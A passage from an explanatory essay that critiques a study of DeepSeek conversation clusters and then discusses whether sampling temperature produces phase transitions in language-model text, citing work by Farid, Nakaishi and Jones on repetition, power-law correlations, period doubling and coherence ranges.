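That is a decent forecast, but it only relates one answer to the text before it. About a fifth of the conversations were close to pornographic, and one of the clusters was "sensual", so some of the success is unsurprising. Bricknell didn't follow the conversations any further, so the results don't show that DeepSeek stays in a cluster or returns to it. A reader also suggested that the clusters might come from the wording of the question and disappear if Bricknell asked for something else, such as a description of the model's current processing.

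### Phases of text

The claim that generated text has distinct phases depending on sampling temperature dates mainly from 2024. According to Farid, Nakaishi and colleagues varied the sampling temperature of GPT-2 and found repetitive text at low temperatures and incoherent text at high ones. Near the boundary between the two, the correlation between parts of the text fell as a power law of the distance between them, much as it does in human writing. Physicists expect power laws at a critical point, so this looked like evidence of a phase transition.

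Power-law correlations in generated text aren't strong evidence of a critical point, because they also arise without one. Suppose a text has patterns on many scales. One kind has strength 1 and fades over a distance of about 1 word, the next has strength 1/2 and fades over 2 words, the next has strength 1/4 and fades over 4, and so on. Each kind fades exponentially, but from about four words onwards their combined strength halves whenever the distance doubles, which is a power law. Human writing has patterns in its phrases, sentences, paragraphs and chapters, and a model that imitates it well at some temperature should reproduce its correlations at that temperature.

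For texts of any fixed length, the softmax also makes every average a smooth function of temperature above zero. So evidence for a transition would again require a change that sharpens as texts get longer, around a temperature that approaches a fixed value.

With the constants that Farid fitted to GPT-2, the chance of staying in an exact loop for 16 cycles drops from 90% to 10% as the temperature rises from about 0.45 to 0.56. For 1,024 cycles, the same drop happens between about 0.35 and 0.42. The range gets narrower, but it also moves down, and it would keep moving towards zero if the formula continued to hold. Being stuck in an exact loop is therefore a poor order parameter for a phase with a fixed boundary, although there could still be a transition in other kinds of repetition.

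A 2026 study by Jones, which Farid also describes, compared model output more exactly with dynamical-systems theory. Jones removed the randomness by feeding a weighted average of all the token vectors back into the model instead of choosing one token. As the temperature changed, the output went through a series of period doublings before becoming chaotic. In a large class of systems, the gaps between successive doublings shrink by a factor that approaches 4.669. In the insect model, the first three doublings come at r = 3, 3.449 and 3.544, so the ratio of the gaps is already about 4.7. Jones reports this kind of scaling. This is better evidence than the shape of a curve because a different ratio would have counted against the theory, but models don't generate ordinary text by averaging tokens.

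In practice, the range of temperatures that gives readable text matters more than whether its edges are phase transitions. Farid counted a text as coherent if it was neither much more repetitive nor much more surprising than human writing. By this measure, 82% of GPT-2's texts were coherent at a temperature of 0.8, but fewer than 25% were at 0.6 or 0.9. The Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters had a wider range, with more than half of their texts coherent from 0.7 to 0.9. These ranges were measured, and no theory predicted the upper limit in advance.

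Farid also tried 18 school mathematics problems on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that reasons at length before answering. It got 11 right at a temperature of 0.6, the setting its developer recommends, but only 5 at 0.2 and 4 at 1.0. With so few problems, the difference between 0.6 and 0.2 could be chance. At 0.2 the model kept rechecking the same step in slightly different words, and ran out of space on 13 of the 18 problems. It never repeated itself exactly, so the formula for leaving a loop doesn't apply.
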